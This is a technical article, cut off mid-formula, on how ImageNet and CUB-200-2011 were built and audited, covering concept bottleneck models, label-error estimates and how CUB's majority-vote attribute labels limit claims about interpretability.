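# ImageNet and CUB-200-2011 as tests of concept learning: what they measure and where their labels limit interpretability claims

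## What do ImageNet and CUB contain, and what counts as a concept in them?

ImageNet and CUB-200-2011 (CUB) are collections of labelled photographs that researchers use to train and compare image classifiers, programs that name what a picture shows. ImageNet covers a wide range of objects, animals and plants, while CUB covers 200 species of bird. Most current classifiers are neural networks with millions of adjustable numbers, and nobody can tell from those numbers why a network answered "crow". Some researchers try to explain such answers through concepts, which are properties or parts that a person can name, such as a striped belly or a hooked beak.

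To check whether a network represents "striped belly", a researcher needs images labeled for whether the belly is striped. CUB provides such labels. Researchers also use ImageNet, which mostly lacks them, because it is large and so many networks were trained on it. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) counts both among the most widely used datasets for testing concept-based explanations.

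### Building ImageNet

In *ImageNet* (2009), Deng, Dong and colleagues took categories from WordNet and then collected images for them. WordNet is a database of English that groups words with the same meaning into "synsets" (synonym sets) and links the synsets by "is a" relations, such as "a coffee table is a table" (*Towards Fairer Datasets*, 2019). Different meanings of a word belong to different synsets, so ImageNet has separate categories for "crane" the bird and "crane" the machine (*Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset*, 2024). WordNet has around 80,000 noun synsets, and Deng and colleagues wanted 500 to 1,000 clean images for most of them. When they published, they had 3.2 million images in 5,247 synsets. By August 2014, ImageNet had 14,197,122 images in 21,841 synsets (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, 2014).

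The team collected the pictures by querying several web image search engines for all of each synset's synonyms, sometimes adding the name of the parent category ("whippet dog" as well as "whippet"). They repeated the queries in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. This gave an average of more than 10,000 candidates per synset, but only about one search result in ten matched the synset.

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, then cleaned the candidate images. Each worker saw the definition of one synset, a link to Wikipedia and a set of images, and marked the images that contained the object, however cluttered the scene. Several workers voted on each image, with more votes for harder categories. For each synset, the team first collected at least ten votes on each image in a sample and used them to estimate how reliable a given tally was. Three unanimous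 "yes" votes gave 99% confidence for "cat" but 90% for "Burmese cat", so candidate images of Burmese cats needed more votes.

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020), in *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, point out that in this procedure the search query fixed the label before any worker looked at the picture. Workers could accept or reject "whippet", but they never chose between "whippet" and "greyhound", and they did not know what the other categories were. This kind of vote is much better at removing pictures of unrelated things than pictures of similar ones.

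Most research uses only part of the database. In 2010 the ImageNet team began running a yearly competition on 1,000 categories, and the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) notes that "ImageNet" usually refers to the 2012 competition data, also called ImageNet-1k. Russakovsky and colleagues, who describe this subset, chose its 1,000 synsets so that none is an ancestor of another, so there is a class for whippets but none for dogs in general. In 2012 they replaced 90 classes with dog breeds to require finer distinctions, and the list has 120 breeds in all. ImageNet-1k has 1,281,167 training images (between 732 and 1,300 per class), 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images.

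Each of these images has only one class label, even if it shows other things. The validation and test images and about 40% of the training images also have bounding boxes, which are tight rectangles around each instance of the labelled object. The standard labels don't include colours, patterns or body parts.

ImageNet has a small set of attribute labels separate from its standard labels. *Download the Object Attributes* offers labels for 25 attributes, including "striped", "furry" and "metallic", on about 400 synsets with 25 images each. Three or four workers judged every attribute, and the label is "ambiguous" where they disagreed. The set covers roughly 10,000 of the database's 14 million images, so it is fair to say that the ImageNet data nearly everyone uses has no attribute labels.

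### Building CUB

CUB has less than a hundredth as many images as ImageNet-1k but far more information about each one. To build it, Wah, Branson and colleagues (*The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, 2011) took the species names from an online field guide, searched Flickr for photographs and had several Mechanical Turk workers check each one. The dataset contains 11,788 photographs of 200 species, with about 60 for most species. It has roughly twice as many images per species as an earlier dataset, CUB-200, and adds the positions of body parts.

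Every photograph in CUB has one bounding box around the bird, a set of attribute labels and a set of part positions. The attribute vocabulary comes from whatbird.com, a bird identification website. Workers answered 28 questions about each image, such as the colour of the belly or the shape of the wing, and the possible answers together make 312 binary attributes. According to the list in *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks* (2026), 16 of the questions concern colours, six concern patterns, four concern shapes, and the remaining two concern bill length and overall size. Some of the distinctions are fine. For example, the 15 options for belly colour include both "red" and "rufous", a reddish brown.

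CUB's part positions mark 15 points on the bird's body. *PEEB* (2024), which describes a classifier built on bird parts, reduces these to 12 by merging left and right pairs: back, beak, belly, breast, crown, forehead, eyes, legs, wings, nape, tail and throat. Five workers per image clicked on each part or marked it as not visible, and Wah and colleagues took the median of the clicks as the true position.

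The attribute labels had no such safeguard. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) describes how one worker per image supplied them, together with a certainty score from 1 (not observable) to 4 (definitely). Five workers marked where the belly is, but only one judged its colour, which matters more for concept research.

The ImageNet and CUB teams built their datasets to support research on visual recognition, not to test explanations. According to the ImageNet project's overview, the field lacked a good benchmark for naming objects, and learning algorithms needed more data. Russakovsky and colleagues describe the competition task as estimating the content of photographs "for the purpose of retrieval and automatic annotation". Wah and colleagues hoped that CUB would help research on telling similar categories apart, on detectors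 that share part models across many categories, on recognition through attributes, and on combining the answers of many crowd workers. Their 2011 baseline program named the right species for 10.3% of uncropped photographs, and for 17.3% when they gave it the true part positions. Their benchmarks did not test whether a program named a bird for reasons that a birdwatcher would accept.

### Classes, attributes and parts

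Papers on ImageNet and CUB use the word "concept" in different ways. For Deng and colleagues, a concept is a synset, so every ImageNet category, such as "whippet", is a concept. Researchers who build explanations from CUB usually mean an attribute, such as "black wing". Others mean a part, and ask whether something inside the network responds to beaks of any colour or shape.

| Meaning of "concept" | Example | ImageNet-1k | CUB |
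|---|---|---|---|
| Object class | whippet; American crow | one label per image, 1,000 classes | one label per image, 200 species |
| Visible attribute | black wing; striped back | no labels | 312 present-or-absent labels per image |
| Object part | beak; tail | no labels | 15 positions per image, with visibility |

The categories in the table overlap. Some ImageNet classes are parts of other classes, such as "car wheel" and "car", which Tsipras and colleagues mention. Most CUB attributes name a body part. *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability* (2026) assigns 248 of the 312 attributes to seven body regions and sets aside those that describe the whole bird, such as overall size. Reporting a score for "black wing" therefore means making a claim about a colour and, implicitly, its location. A network could get the colour right by looking at a black head. The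 attribute label alone would not reveal this, but a researcher can at least check for it using the part positions.

How informative a result is also depends on which meaning of "concept" is used. A unit that responds to whippets is unsurprising in a network trained on ImageNet-1k, because the network was trained to tell whippets from 999 other classes. A unit that responds to stripes on both zebras and shirts would be more interesting because no training label identifies stripes, but the lack of stripe labels also makes the finding harder to confirm.

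### A concept bottleneck model, followed through one bird

The concept bottleneck model (CBM) tied CUB to concept research. In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), Koh, Nguyen and colleagues revived the method from earlier work on faces and animals. An ordinary classifier learns to predict species directly from pixels, whereas a CBM first predicts a list of named concepts. If $x$ is the image, the first part of the model, $g$, computes one score per concept, $\hat{c} = g(x)$. The second part, $f$, computes the class from those scores alone, $\hat{y} = f(\hat{c})$, which is why the model is called a "bottleneck".

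Take a photograph of a crow on a fence (the scores that follow are invented). In the CUB experiments of Koh and colleagues, $g$ is Inception-v3, an existing image network, which they adapted so that it outputs 112 concept scores. For the crow it might return 0.96 for "black wing", 0.93 for "black belly", 0.90 for "solid wing" and 0.02 for "yellow breast". The second part is a single linear layer: for each species $s$ it adds up the concept scores with learned weights,

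$$\text{score}_s = b_s + \sum_{j=1}^{112} w_{s,j}\,\hat{c}_j ,$$

and the species with the highest total wins. If "crow" has large positive weights on the black attributes and a negative weight on "yellow breast", the crow wins here, and a person can see which concepts contributed and by how much.

Suppose glare on the feathers led $g$ to return 0.80 for "grey wing" and 0.15 for "black wing", and the model answered with some grey-winged species. A person who cannot tell one crow from another can still see that the wing is black. She corrects the wing colour, $f$ runs again on the corrected scores, and the answer may change to "crow". Koh and colleagues call this an intervention. They correct related concepts together, such as all the wing colours, because a person would name the colour once rather than answer yes or no for each option. In their experiments, a program rather than a person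 made the corrections, using the dataset's labels and leaving out concepts that were not visible in the photograph.

Two numbers usually summarise such a model. Task accuracy is the share of test images for which $\hat{y}$ is the right species. Concept accuracy is the share of image–concept pairs on which the predicted concept, present or absent, matches the label:

$$\text{concept accuracy} = \frac{1}{nk}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}\left[\hat{c}_{ij} = c_{ij}\right],$$

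with $n$ images, $k$ concepts and each score rounded to 0 or 1. The usual division of CUB, as *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (2025) gives it, has 4,796 training, 1,198 validation and 5,794 test images, so with 112 concepts the average runs over some 649,000 pairs. Most of those pairs are "absent", since a bird with a black wing lacks the other wing colours, and a model that answered "absent" every time would already be right on a large majority of them. Concept accuracies on CUB look high partly for this reason.

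Koh and colleagues consider concept accuracy important because they argue that correcting a concept should have a sensible effect if the predicted concepts agree with the true ones, but that there is no reason to expect this if agreement is poor. They add in a footnote that a model can reach high concept accuracy by learning spurious correlations if the test images share them.

How the two halves learn makes a difference as well. In the "independent" version $f$ learns from the true concept labels and never sees the mistakes of $g$ during training. In the "sequential" version $g$ learns first, and $f$ then learns from its predictions. The "joint" version trains both halves at once and minimises

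$$L_{\text{class}} + \lambda \sum_j L_{\text{concept } j} ,$$

where each $L$ measures an error and $\lambda$ sets the price of getting concepts wrong. With a small $\lambda$ the model can bend the meaning of a concept score whenever that helps to name the species. Koh and colleagues used 0.01 for CUB.

Koh and colleagues derived the 112 concepts from the 312 attributes that Wah and colleagues collected. They found the single-worker labels noisy, so they took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crow photographs have the label "black wing", every crow gets it. They then dropped attributes that belonged to fewer than ten species after the vote. They acknowledge that the vote ignores hidden body parts and differences of sex and age. Most later work uses these class-level labels, which give every photograph of a species the same concepts. *If Concept Bottlenecks are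 the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) prints a concept list for CUB that has only six of the fifteen belly colours (brown, grey, yellow, black, white and buff), so a model with that list cannot label a belly as red.

### Why birds looked like the right test

ImageNet's 1,000 classes include spiked helmets and car wheels, which differ so much that nearly any cue will separate them. It would be hard to write a short list of attributes that all the classes share and that also tells them apart. Birds, by contrast, all have the same parts, as Wah and colleagues stress, and species within a group such as the sparrows differ in a handful of visible traits. Researchers call this a fine-grained setting. Field guides have long described birds by such traits, so the vocabulary already existed, and people had shown that it works for identification.

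Earlier systems had also handed some of the work to a person. *Visual Recognition with Humans in the Loop* describes a system that plays a visual version of twenty questions. It combines computer vision with a user's answers about simple attributes, and tries to identify the class in few questions. *Multiclass Recognition and Part Localization with Humans in the Loop*, by Wah, Branson and colleagues, extends the idea by having the user click on parts as well as answer yes-or-no questions. In both systems, the user could not have named the category unaided. Intervention on a CBM relies on the same gap, since most people can recognise a wing colour but few can recognise a species.

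Attributes that recur across species were also meant to help networks learn the attributes themselves. Many birds have black wings, in many poses and against many backgrounds, so the hope was that a network trained on all of them would be less likely to learn "crow" or "fence" in place of "black wing". Saralajew and colleagues accept that CUB is a natural testbed for these reasons, but they object that photographs of one species share many cues beyond the listed attributes. A network can use those cues to recognise the species and then fill in the attributes. This shortcut is available because traits are closely tied to species, which also made birds attractive as a test case.

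### Training images, concept labels and test images

A dataset can supply an experiment on concepts with images for training the network, names and labels for the concepts, and images for measuring the result. Bad training labels change the network, bad concept labels change what the explanation means, and bad test labels distort the score without changing either.

CUB fills all three roles in the usual CBM experiment. ImageNet almost never supplies the attributes, so researchers have to get them elsewhere. In *Direct Preference Optimization for Adaptive Concept-based Explanations* (2025), a separate model, Concept-QA, labelled ImageNet images for a vocabulary of 4,523 statements, and the experiments kept the 400 most common. *CE-FAM* (2025), which explains classifiers by combining their internal activation maps, learns concepts from ImageNet's training images and evaluates on its validation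 images. One of its evaluations instead uses the 85 animal attributes in another dataset, Animals with Attributes 2, as concepts. When a result "on ImageNet" mentions stripes, it helps to know who or what decided which images had them.

Most results on CUB also involve ImageNet. CUB has fewer than 5,000 training photographs, which is few for a large network, so Koh and colleagues, like many others, started from an Inception-v3 already trained on ImageNet. The visual features the network uses to recognize birds therefore come partly from ImageNet's classes, which include many birds. Caltech's download page for CUB opens with a warning that some CUB photographs are also in ImageNet, so a network pretrained on ImageNet may be tested on photographs it was trained on.

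## How accurate are ImageNet's labels?

About one in eight class labels in ImageNet's validation set is wrong, according to the most recent full check, and a third of the images show objects from more than one ImageNet class. Both facts affect research on explanations, because researchers usually rely on an image's label to judge whether a network used the right object.

### Relabelling the validation images

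*Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) relabelled all 50,000 validation images from scratch and named the result ReImageNet. Nearly everyone tests on these images because the official test labels are not public.

The team recruited and trained seven people to do the labelling. They were not experts in difficult areas such as wildlife, though the group included geology specialists, dog enthusiasts and car enthusiasts. Each annotator took one group of related classes at a time, looked through the images, and wrote a working definition of every class before labelling anything. The original workers had started with a fixed definition and then looked at the pictures. Some definitions changed a lot. For example, WordNet defines "ear, spike, capitulum" as a spike of grain, but most of the pictures in that class show corn.

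A detector called OWLv2 proposed up to five boxes per image, which annotators could accept, edit or ignore. Next to the image they saw example photographs of the 20 most likely classes according to OpenCLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. They then drew a box around every object that stood out on first viewing. The team had originally asked for every visible object, but dropped this because some objects were only a few dozen pixels wide and recognisable only from context, which made the labels depend on how hard each person looked. Annotators also tagged toys and drawings, reflections, and crowds of the same object. These tags don't record stripes or colours, so ImageNet still lacks attribute labels like CUB's.

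The counts by category are as follows.

| What the annotators found | Images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One valid class, and the original label names it | 28,685 | 57.4% |
| One valid class, and the original label is wrong | 2,763 | 5.5% |
| Several valid classes, including the original label | 15,279 | 30.6% |
| Several valid classes, and the original label is wrong | 1,387 | 2.8% |
| No object from any ImageNet class | 1,886 | 3.8% |

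Volkov and colleagues summarise this as about 12% incorrect labels, 33.3% of images with several valid classes, and 3.8% with none. The 12% includes the 3.8%. The two rows with a wrong label add up to 4,150 images (8.3%), and the 1,886 images with no valid class bring the total to 6,036 (12.1%). Most of the images with several valid classes are not mislabelled, since the original label is one of the valid classes in about 92% of them.

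There are good reasons not to treat ReImageNet's labels as definitive. All seven annotators have a European background, and they relied on online resources for wildlife. The model suggestions may also have influenced their answers, and nobody has measured by how much. In an earlier pass over 625 classes, described in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) rechecked images where the language model GPT-4o disagreed with their new labels. They showed annotators the competing answers without saying which was whose. In about half of the disputed cases, the annotators adopted GPT-4o's answer or added it to their own. This probably means that careful human labels still contained many mistakes on hard images, but an annotator can also defer to a plausible suggestion without knowing its source, so the influence of suggestions is hard to judge.

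A second verification round, with final guidelines and stronger model suggestions, is still under way, and Volkov and colleagues expect it to make only minor changes. They make no claim about the 1.28 million training images, and nobody has relabelled all of those by hand.

### Why earlier audits gave different figures

Published estimates of the error rate of ImageNet's labels range from 6% to 20%. Most of that spread comes from which images people checked and what they counted as an error.

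In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) used six networks to choose which images needed human review. If all six networks' predictions agreed with the original label, the researchers kept it without review. Five raters judged each of the remaining 24,889 images against up to eight candidate classes at once, so they could compare classes such as "quill" and "feather boa". A statistical model then weighted the raters' answers by their reliability. For animals, it treated the original label as a sixth vote. The resulting labels, known as ReaL, cover 46,837 images and include the original label for 90.02% of them. The other 3,163 images have no label.

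ReaL gives an error rate of 10.0% if one leaves out the 3,163 images without a ReaL label, or 15.7% if one counts them as wrong. Some of these images have no ReaL label because the raters were unsure, which doesn't mean that ImageNet's label is wrong. ReImageNet's 12.1% falls between the two figures.

The two relabellings agree less about individual images than these totals suggest. Guo (2026) compared them image by image in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, using error rates of 15.7% for ReaL and 11.1% for ReImageNet (lower than 12.1% because he excluded the 2% of images with an unsure annotation). They agree on whether the label is right for 86% of images, but two audits that rejected labels at random at those rates would agree on about 77%. The two error rates and the 86% agreement imply that both audits reject the label for only about 6% of images. So it is much safer to quote an overall error rate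 than to call a particular image mislabelled based on one audit.

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, produced both the lowest and the highest estimate. They used a network's predicted probabilities to flag 5,440 validation images with doubtful labels, and five Mechanical Turk workers checked each one. The workers confirmed 2,916 errors, or 5.8% of the validation set. This is a lower bound because they did not check the other 44,560 images. Experts then reviewed a sample that included unflagged images and found a problem with 16.0% of the unflagged ones, which raised the estimate for the whole set to about 20%.

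However, Northcutt and colleagues count an image as an error if it shows both the labelled class and another one. Such images account for 9.1 percentage points of the 16.0% error rate among unflagged images. Without them, the same figures give an overall error rate of roughly 9% to 11%, depending on whether one uses the experts' or the workers' judgements for the flagged images. That is close to what the later relabelling found, so the 20% and 12% estimates differ mainly because they use different definitions of an error.

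The share of images with several valid classes also varies, from 14.9% in ReaL to 33.3% in ReImageNet. Tsipras and colleagues found a share of 21.6% in 10,000 validation images, ten per class, after workers chose a label for each distinct object from a short list of candidates. Half of the ReaL images kept a single label that no person had reviewed, which lowers its figure, and the ReImageNet annotators began by labelling everything they could find. The true share depends on how small or incidental an object can be and still count.

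### Classes that overlap

Some labels can't be right or wrong, because the classes are unclear. No class is an ancestor of another in WordNet, but two classes can describe the same photographs. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024) lists 151 classes with problems of this kind. "Laptop" and "notebook" now mean the same thing. African elephants are usually also "tuskers". A space bar is part of a computer keyboard, and each has its own class. WordNet defines "sunglass" as a lens that focuses sunlight to start a fire, but the photographs under that label show ordinary sunglasses, which have a separate class.

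An explanation of why a network answered "sunglass" rather than "sunglasses" would have to be based on something unrelated to the meaning of the two words.

"Tiger cat", which is supposed to mean a cat with a striped coat, is a worse case for anyone interested in stripes. When Kisel and colleagues ran OpenCLIP on the training images of this class, it classified 57.2% as tabby cats, 23.8% as tigers, and 6.9% as tiger cats. They believe 23.8% is a fair estimate of the share that really show tigers, so a researcher who used this class as a set of striped house cats would get a tiger about a quarter of the time. A concept learned from these images might still respond to stripes, but it could also respond to jungle grass.

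The training and validation images also differ. The ImageNet team collected the validation images up to three years later, by a similar procedure. In the "canoe" class, most training images show canoes, while every validation image shows a kayak. In the "planetarium" class, 34 of the 50 validation images show the same building in Buenos Aires. These differences are a problem for methods such as CE-FAM that learn concepts on one set and test them on the other. A low validation score for "canoe" could mean that the method failed to learn the concept, or that it learned to recognize canoes and was tested on kayaks.

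Kisel and colleagues confirmed an earlier finding that 797 validation images are exact copies of training images, and in every case the copies have different labels. The ImageNet team had apparently removed duplicates only within each class. A network that has memorized the training image and its label will get the validation copy wrong.

### What ecologists found in the animal classes

Wild animals make up 27% of ImageNet-1k, and most people can't identify them reliably. In *Bugs in the Data*, Luccioni and Rolnick (2022) had 20 experts with at least graduate-level training in the relevant animals check all 13,450 validation images in the 269 wild-animal classes. The experts judged 12.3% of the labels wrong. They also found that 11.5% of the classes have no clear definition and 11.9% overlap with another class.

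Error rates vary widely. Birds have the lowest, at 7%, and reptiles the highest, at 27%. In 16 classes at least half of the images are mislabeled, and in five classes more than 90% are. Only two of the 50 images in the class "black-footed ferret" show that species, which is rare, nocturnal and seldom photographed. Nearly all the others show pet ferrets indoors. In "centipede", 60% of the images are mislabeled, and most of those show millipedes or furry caterpillars. Kisel and colleagues also hired a zoologist to check four weasel-like classes. The zoologist accepted 2% of the images labeled black-footed ferret, 32% of those labeled polecat, 44% of those labeled weasel and 68% of those labeled mink.

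The ecologists' 12.3% doesn't confirm ReImageNet's similar 12.1%, because the two figures cover different images. The ReImageNet annotators may also have missed some species errors. The 625 classes in the earlier pass by Kisel and colleagues mostly leave out difficult wildlife and contain 4,317 wrong labels, including images with no valid class. The full ReImageNet has 6,036, which leaves 1,719 errors in the 18,750 images of the other 375 classes, or 9.2%. If the annotators had recognised every misnamed snake and crab, the rate there would probably be at least as high as the ecologists' 12.3%. This comparison is crude, because the two sets of classes don't match exactly and the labels may have changed between the two passes.

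The mislabelled pet ferrets are perhaps the clearest example of how label errors can make explanations hard to judge. A network trained on similar pictures could learn to associate "black-footed ferret" with living rooms. A heat map that highlighted the sofa would then look absurd to someone who trusted the label, even if it described the network's behaviour accurately.

### Errors in test sets built from ImageNet

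Several other test sets reuse ImageNet's classes, often with new photographs, to check how well networks classify unusual images. Volkov and colleagues estimated the minimum number of label errors in six of them. They looked only at images where two quite different models, GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2-g, gave the same answer. On ImageNet, that shared answer rarely contradicts the new labels. If it contradicts the labels far more often in another test set, the extra contradictions are probably label errors.

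By this method, the contradiction rate in the six sets was 1.7 to 5.8 times that on ImageNet. That implies at least 436 wrong labels among the 10,000 images of ImageNet-V2, a set of new photographs collected by ImageNet's original procedure, and at least 2,861 among the 50,889 drawings of ImageNet-Sketch. The estimate assumes that two models are no more likely to make the same mistake on the new images than on the old ones, and I would be cautious about assuming this for sketches.

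 Drawings leave out detail, and two models could easily misread the same sparse outline in the same way.

Test sets of "hard" images can also collect labelling errors. Researchers often build them from images that existing networks get wrong, but a network that answers correctly is marked wrong if the label is wrong. Guo ran 66 ImageNet-trained classifiers on the validation set, and all of them failed on 1,892 images. Among the 1,833 of these with a clear annotation in ReImageNet, 61% have a wrong label, and another 26% have a correct label but show several labelled objects. Only 11% are correctly labelled pictures of one object that no network recognises, which is what a hard test set should contain. The relabelling behind these figures used model suggestions, which could push the 61% up somewhat, but Guo found a similar rate of 67% on ImageNet-V2 using a separate human relabelling.

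Label error rates differ between published test sets. By ReImageNet's labels, 32% of the ImageNet images in the ImageNet-Hard benchmark have no correct label among the accepted answers. For ImageNet-A, where people selected clear single-object images after the networks had failed on them, one annotator's blind check found a rate of 10% (95% confidence interval 5% to 16%), which is no worse than ImageNet itself. Researchers who use explanations to learn why networks fail should therefore check the labels first, especially when every network fails on the same image.

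### A mouse, a keyboard and a desk

One photograph in ReImageNet was originally labeled "computer mouse". The annotators kept that label and added seven other ImageNet classes: computer keyboard, space bar, desk, mobile phone, T-shirt, hooded sweatshirt and window shade.

Suppose a researcher wants to explain a network's answer for such a picture with a heat map, which colours each pixel by how much it contributed to the score of a chosen class. In this invented example, the map puts 15% of its heat on the mouse, 60% on the keyboard and the rest on the desk. ImageNet's original boxes cover only the labelled class, so the picture has one box, around the mouse. A simple test counts the map as a hit if its hottest point falls inside the box, and this map misses. Another test scores the map by the share of its heat inside the box, which here is 0.15.

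Whether those scores are fair depends on which class the map was meant to explain, as the following table shows for the hit-or-miss test.

| Class the map explains | Hottest point | Scored with the mouse box only | Scored with a box for every class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer mouse | mouse | hit | hit |
| Computer mouse | keyboard | miss | miss, with the heat on a known object |
| Computer keyboard | keyboard | miss | hit |
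| Computer keyboard | mouse | hit | miss |

If the network predicted "computer keyboard", the original label makes both the prediction and the map look wrong, although both are right. The last row shows the opposite mistake, in which a poor map counts as correct because the only available box happens to contain its hottest point. More boxes correct both cases. A map for "computer mouse" that highlights the keyboard still counts as a miss, but the miss is more informative. The researcher sees that the keyboard contributed to the score for "mouse", instead of seeing heat on unlabeled background, and can cover the keyboard to find out whether the score drops.

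A box can also include objects other than the one it labels. The desk's box probably contains the keyboard and mouse, so a heatmap that highlights the keyboard would also count as a hit for "desk". Outlining each object's shape would avoid this. The ReImageNet annotators marked only what stood out, so the lack of a box is weak evidence that an object is absent.

Incomplete labels can also distort a test of a concept inside the network. A researcher might check a unit that responds to keyboards by reading the labels of the 100 images that activate it most. If all 100 show a keyboard but only 55 are labeled "computer keyboard", and the others have labels such as "computer mouse" or "desktop computer", the unit would seem to be right 55% of the time. With complete labels, it would be right 100% of the time. The example is realistic, since Beyer and colleagues found a keyboard in 78% of the "desktop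 computer" images and a monitor in 87%. Because monitors and desktop computers appear together so often, a unit that responds only to monitors could be mistaken for a detector of desktop computers. To tell the two apart, the researcher needs images of desktop computers without monitors, which are easy to find only with multiple labels per image.

### Networks learn which label ImageNet prefers

When a picture has several valid labels, its contents alone don't determine which one ImageNet uses. Beyer and colleagues calculated how often a network would match ImageNet's label if it could only guess among the valid ones. For "desktop computer", guessing would match the label 29.9% of the time, yet two strong networks matched it 71.1% of the time. They must have picked up cues about where the label came from. Photographs found by searching for "desktop computer" may be composed differently from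 those found by searching for "monitor", even if both show the same objects.

An accurate explanation of such a network could therefore highlight framing or background, and a test against object boxes would penalise it.

Northcutt and colleagues report a related effect on the 1,428 images where workers agreed on a different label. NASNet, a large network, ranks first of 34 on the original labels of these images and 29th on the corrected ones, while the much smaller ResNet-18 goes from last to first. They suggest that larger networks learn the systematic errors better. The selection of images may also favour ResNet-18, because they used a closely related network, ResNet-50, to flag the images and propose the corrected labels. The results of Volkov and colleagues don't depend on this kind of selection and still show a difference between types of model. With the new labels, GPT-5.4 gains 5.1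 percentage points of accuracy, whereas EVA-02, the best of their networks trained on ImageNet, gains 0.05.

### What happens when the surroundings are gone

ReImageNet's boxes let researchers test how much networks rely on the rest of the picture. Volkov and colleagues cut out every box, producing 96,051 tight crops that average 33% of the original area. They also made 38,628 expanded crops, each extended as far as possible without touching another box. Each expanded crop contains one annotated object, and on average these crops cover 82% of the picture.

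| Model | Whole image | Largest object, tight crop | All objects, tight crops | Expanded crops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 (trained on ImageNet labels) | 91.4% | 80.6% | 58.0% | 77.8% |
| SigLIP2-g (trained on images with text) | 89.0% | 82.2% | 71.4% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 4 (multimodal language model) | 75.4% | 69.8% | 59.7% | 65.8% |

EVA-02 loses 33.5 points on the tight crops, twice as much as Gemma 4. Cropping changes more than the context, so this drop can't be read as the share of answers that depend on context. Volkov and colleagues point out that many crops are small and, once enlarged, look unlike anything in the training data. The scoring is also stricter, because any valid class is accepted for a whole image, but only "computer keyboard" is accepted for a crop of the keyboard.

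EVA-02 still loses 10.8 points on the crops of the largest object, which reduce the first problem, and some of that loss is probably due to missing context. A cleaner experiment would keep the object at its original size and position, blank out everything else, and require the same answer before and after. Until someone does that for the full set of boxes, the crops are reasonable evidence that networks use an object's surroundings, but they don't reliably show how much. That evidence is enough to make a heat map's low score against an object's box ambiguous. If the heat map for a mouse highlights the keyboard, the map may be wrong, or the network may use keyboards to recognise mice.

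## How reliable are CUB's labels?

CUB's species labels are fairly accurate. Bird experts who checked all 11,788 photographs found that about 4% had the wrong species label, a lower rate than the audits found for ImageNet's classes. The attribute labels, which concept research depends on, are much less reliable. For nearly one in five image–attribute pairs, the label a worker gave the photograph differs from the one most researchers train on.

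### One worker's answers

Each photograph's attributes were labelled by one crowd worker, who was not a bird expert and marked each answer as not visible (1), guessing (2), probably (3) or definitely (4). When they released the dataset, Wah and colleagues warned that attributes and part positions are more prone to error and personal judgement than class labels. With only one worker per photograph, nobody can tell from the attribute labels how often a second person would have agreed.

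CUB's labels are also hard to clean up, for two reasons. *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems* (Collins, Raman and colleagues, 2023) points out that CUB doesn't record which worker labelled which attributes, so a researcher can't find a careless worker and drop that person's answers. The certainty score is also recorded for a whole question rather than for each possible answer, so a worker who answers "probably" about a beak might be torn between two similar shapes or might have no idea.

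To use the score in a model, a researcher has to turn "probably" into a number, and no one knows what number the workers had in mind. Collins and colleagues tried several numbers when correcting the predictions of a concept embedding model (CEM), a variant of the CBM that passes the class predictor a vector for each concept and not only a score. Their choice changed the model's species accuracy after correction, sometimes dramatically.

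### From 312 attributes to 112

Most researchers train on the majority-vote labels of Koh and colleagues, which assign an attribute to every photograph of a species if more than half of that species' photographs were originally labelled with it. Koh and colleagues kept only the 112 of CUB's 312 attributes that at least ten species have after the vote.

The vote corrects random mistakes well. If each of 60 workers had an 80% chance of noticing a black wing, the chance of half or fewer noticing it would be below one in a million. But the vote can't correct mistakes that many workers share, and it adds errors where birds of the same species look different.

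The ten-species cut discards 200 attributes, including some that would be very useful for identification. For example, a trait shared by only nine species narrows 200 candidates to nine, but the cut removes it. Because species are counted after the vote, the cut can also remove an attribute that many species show in a minority of their photographs. People whom Collins and colleagues asked to describe CUB birds assigned substantial probability to attributes that the cut removes.

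### A species with two crown colours

A hypothetical species has 60 photographs, of which 35 show males with a red crown and 25 show females with a brown one. The crown is visible in every photograph, every worker names its colour correctly, and enough other species have red or brown crowns for both attributes to meet the ten-species minimum.

"Red crown" gets 35 of 60 votes (58%) and "brown crown" gets 25 (42%), so all 60 birds are now labeled as having a red crown and none as having a brown one.

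| | 35 males | 25 females |
|---|---|---|
| Crown in the photograph | red | brown |
| "Red crown" after the vote | present | present |
| "Brown crown" after the vote | absent | absent |
| Wrong labels per photograph | 0 | 2 |

Although the workers made no mistakes, the vote produced 50 wrong labels. An observer who read every photograph correctly would match only 70 of the 120 voted labels for these two attributes, or 58.3%. A model that recognised each bird's species and output the standard attribute list for that species would score 100%, even though it would describe 25 brown crowns as red.

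A longer list of attributes hides the problem. If the vocabulary has six crown colours, the other four are absent for every bird, and the observer's score rises to 310 of 360, or 86.1%. If she agrees with the voted labels on the rest of the 112 attributes, she scores 99.3%, which is still lower than the model's score.

Koh and colleagues also use the voted labels as the "corrections" in their simulated interventions. For a female of the invented species, the correction would replace a correct "brown" with "red", whereas a person looking at the bird would change "red" to "brown".

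Voting can also leave a species without a colour label. Suppose all 60 birds of another invented species have a pale brownish belly, which 26 workers call "buff", 22 call "brown" and 12 call "white". No answer gets more than 30 votes, so the voted labels give the species none of these belly colours. "Buff" could plausibly cause this problem, because the people Collins and colleagues recruited rarely chose it even where it was appropriate.

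### How often the two sets of labels agree

Saralajew and colleagues measured how far the vote moves the real labels. They kept the 112 attributes of Koh and colleagues and compared each photograph's original labels with those of its species. Let $c_{ij}$ be the worker's label for attribute $j$ in photograph $i$, let $v_{ij}$ be the voted label, and let $K_t$ be the set of pairs for which the worker's certainty was at least $t$. Then

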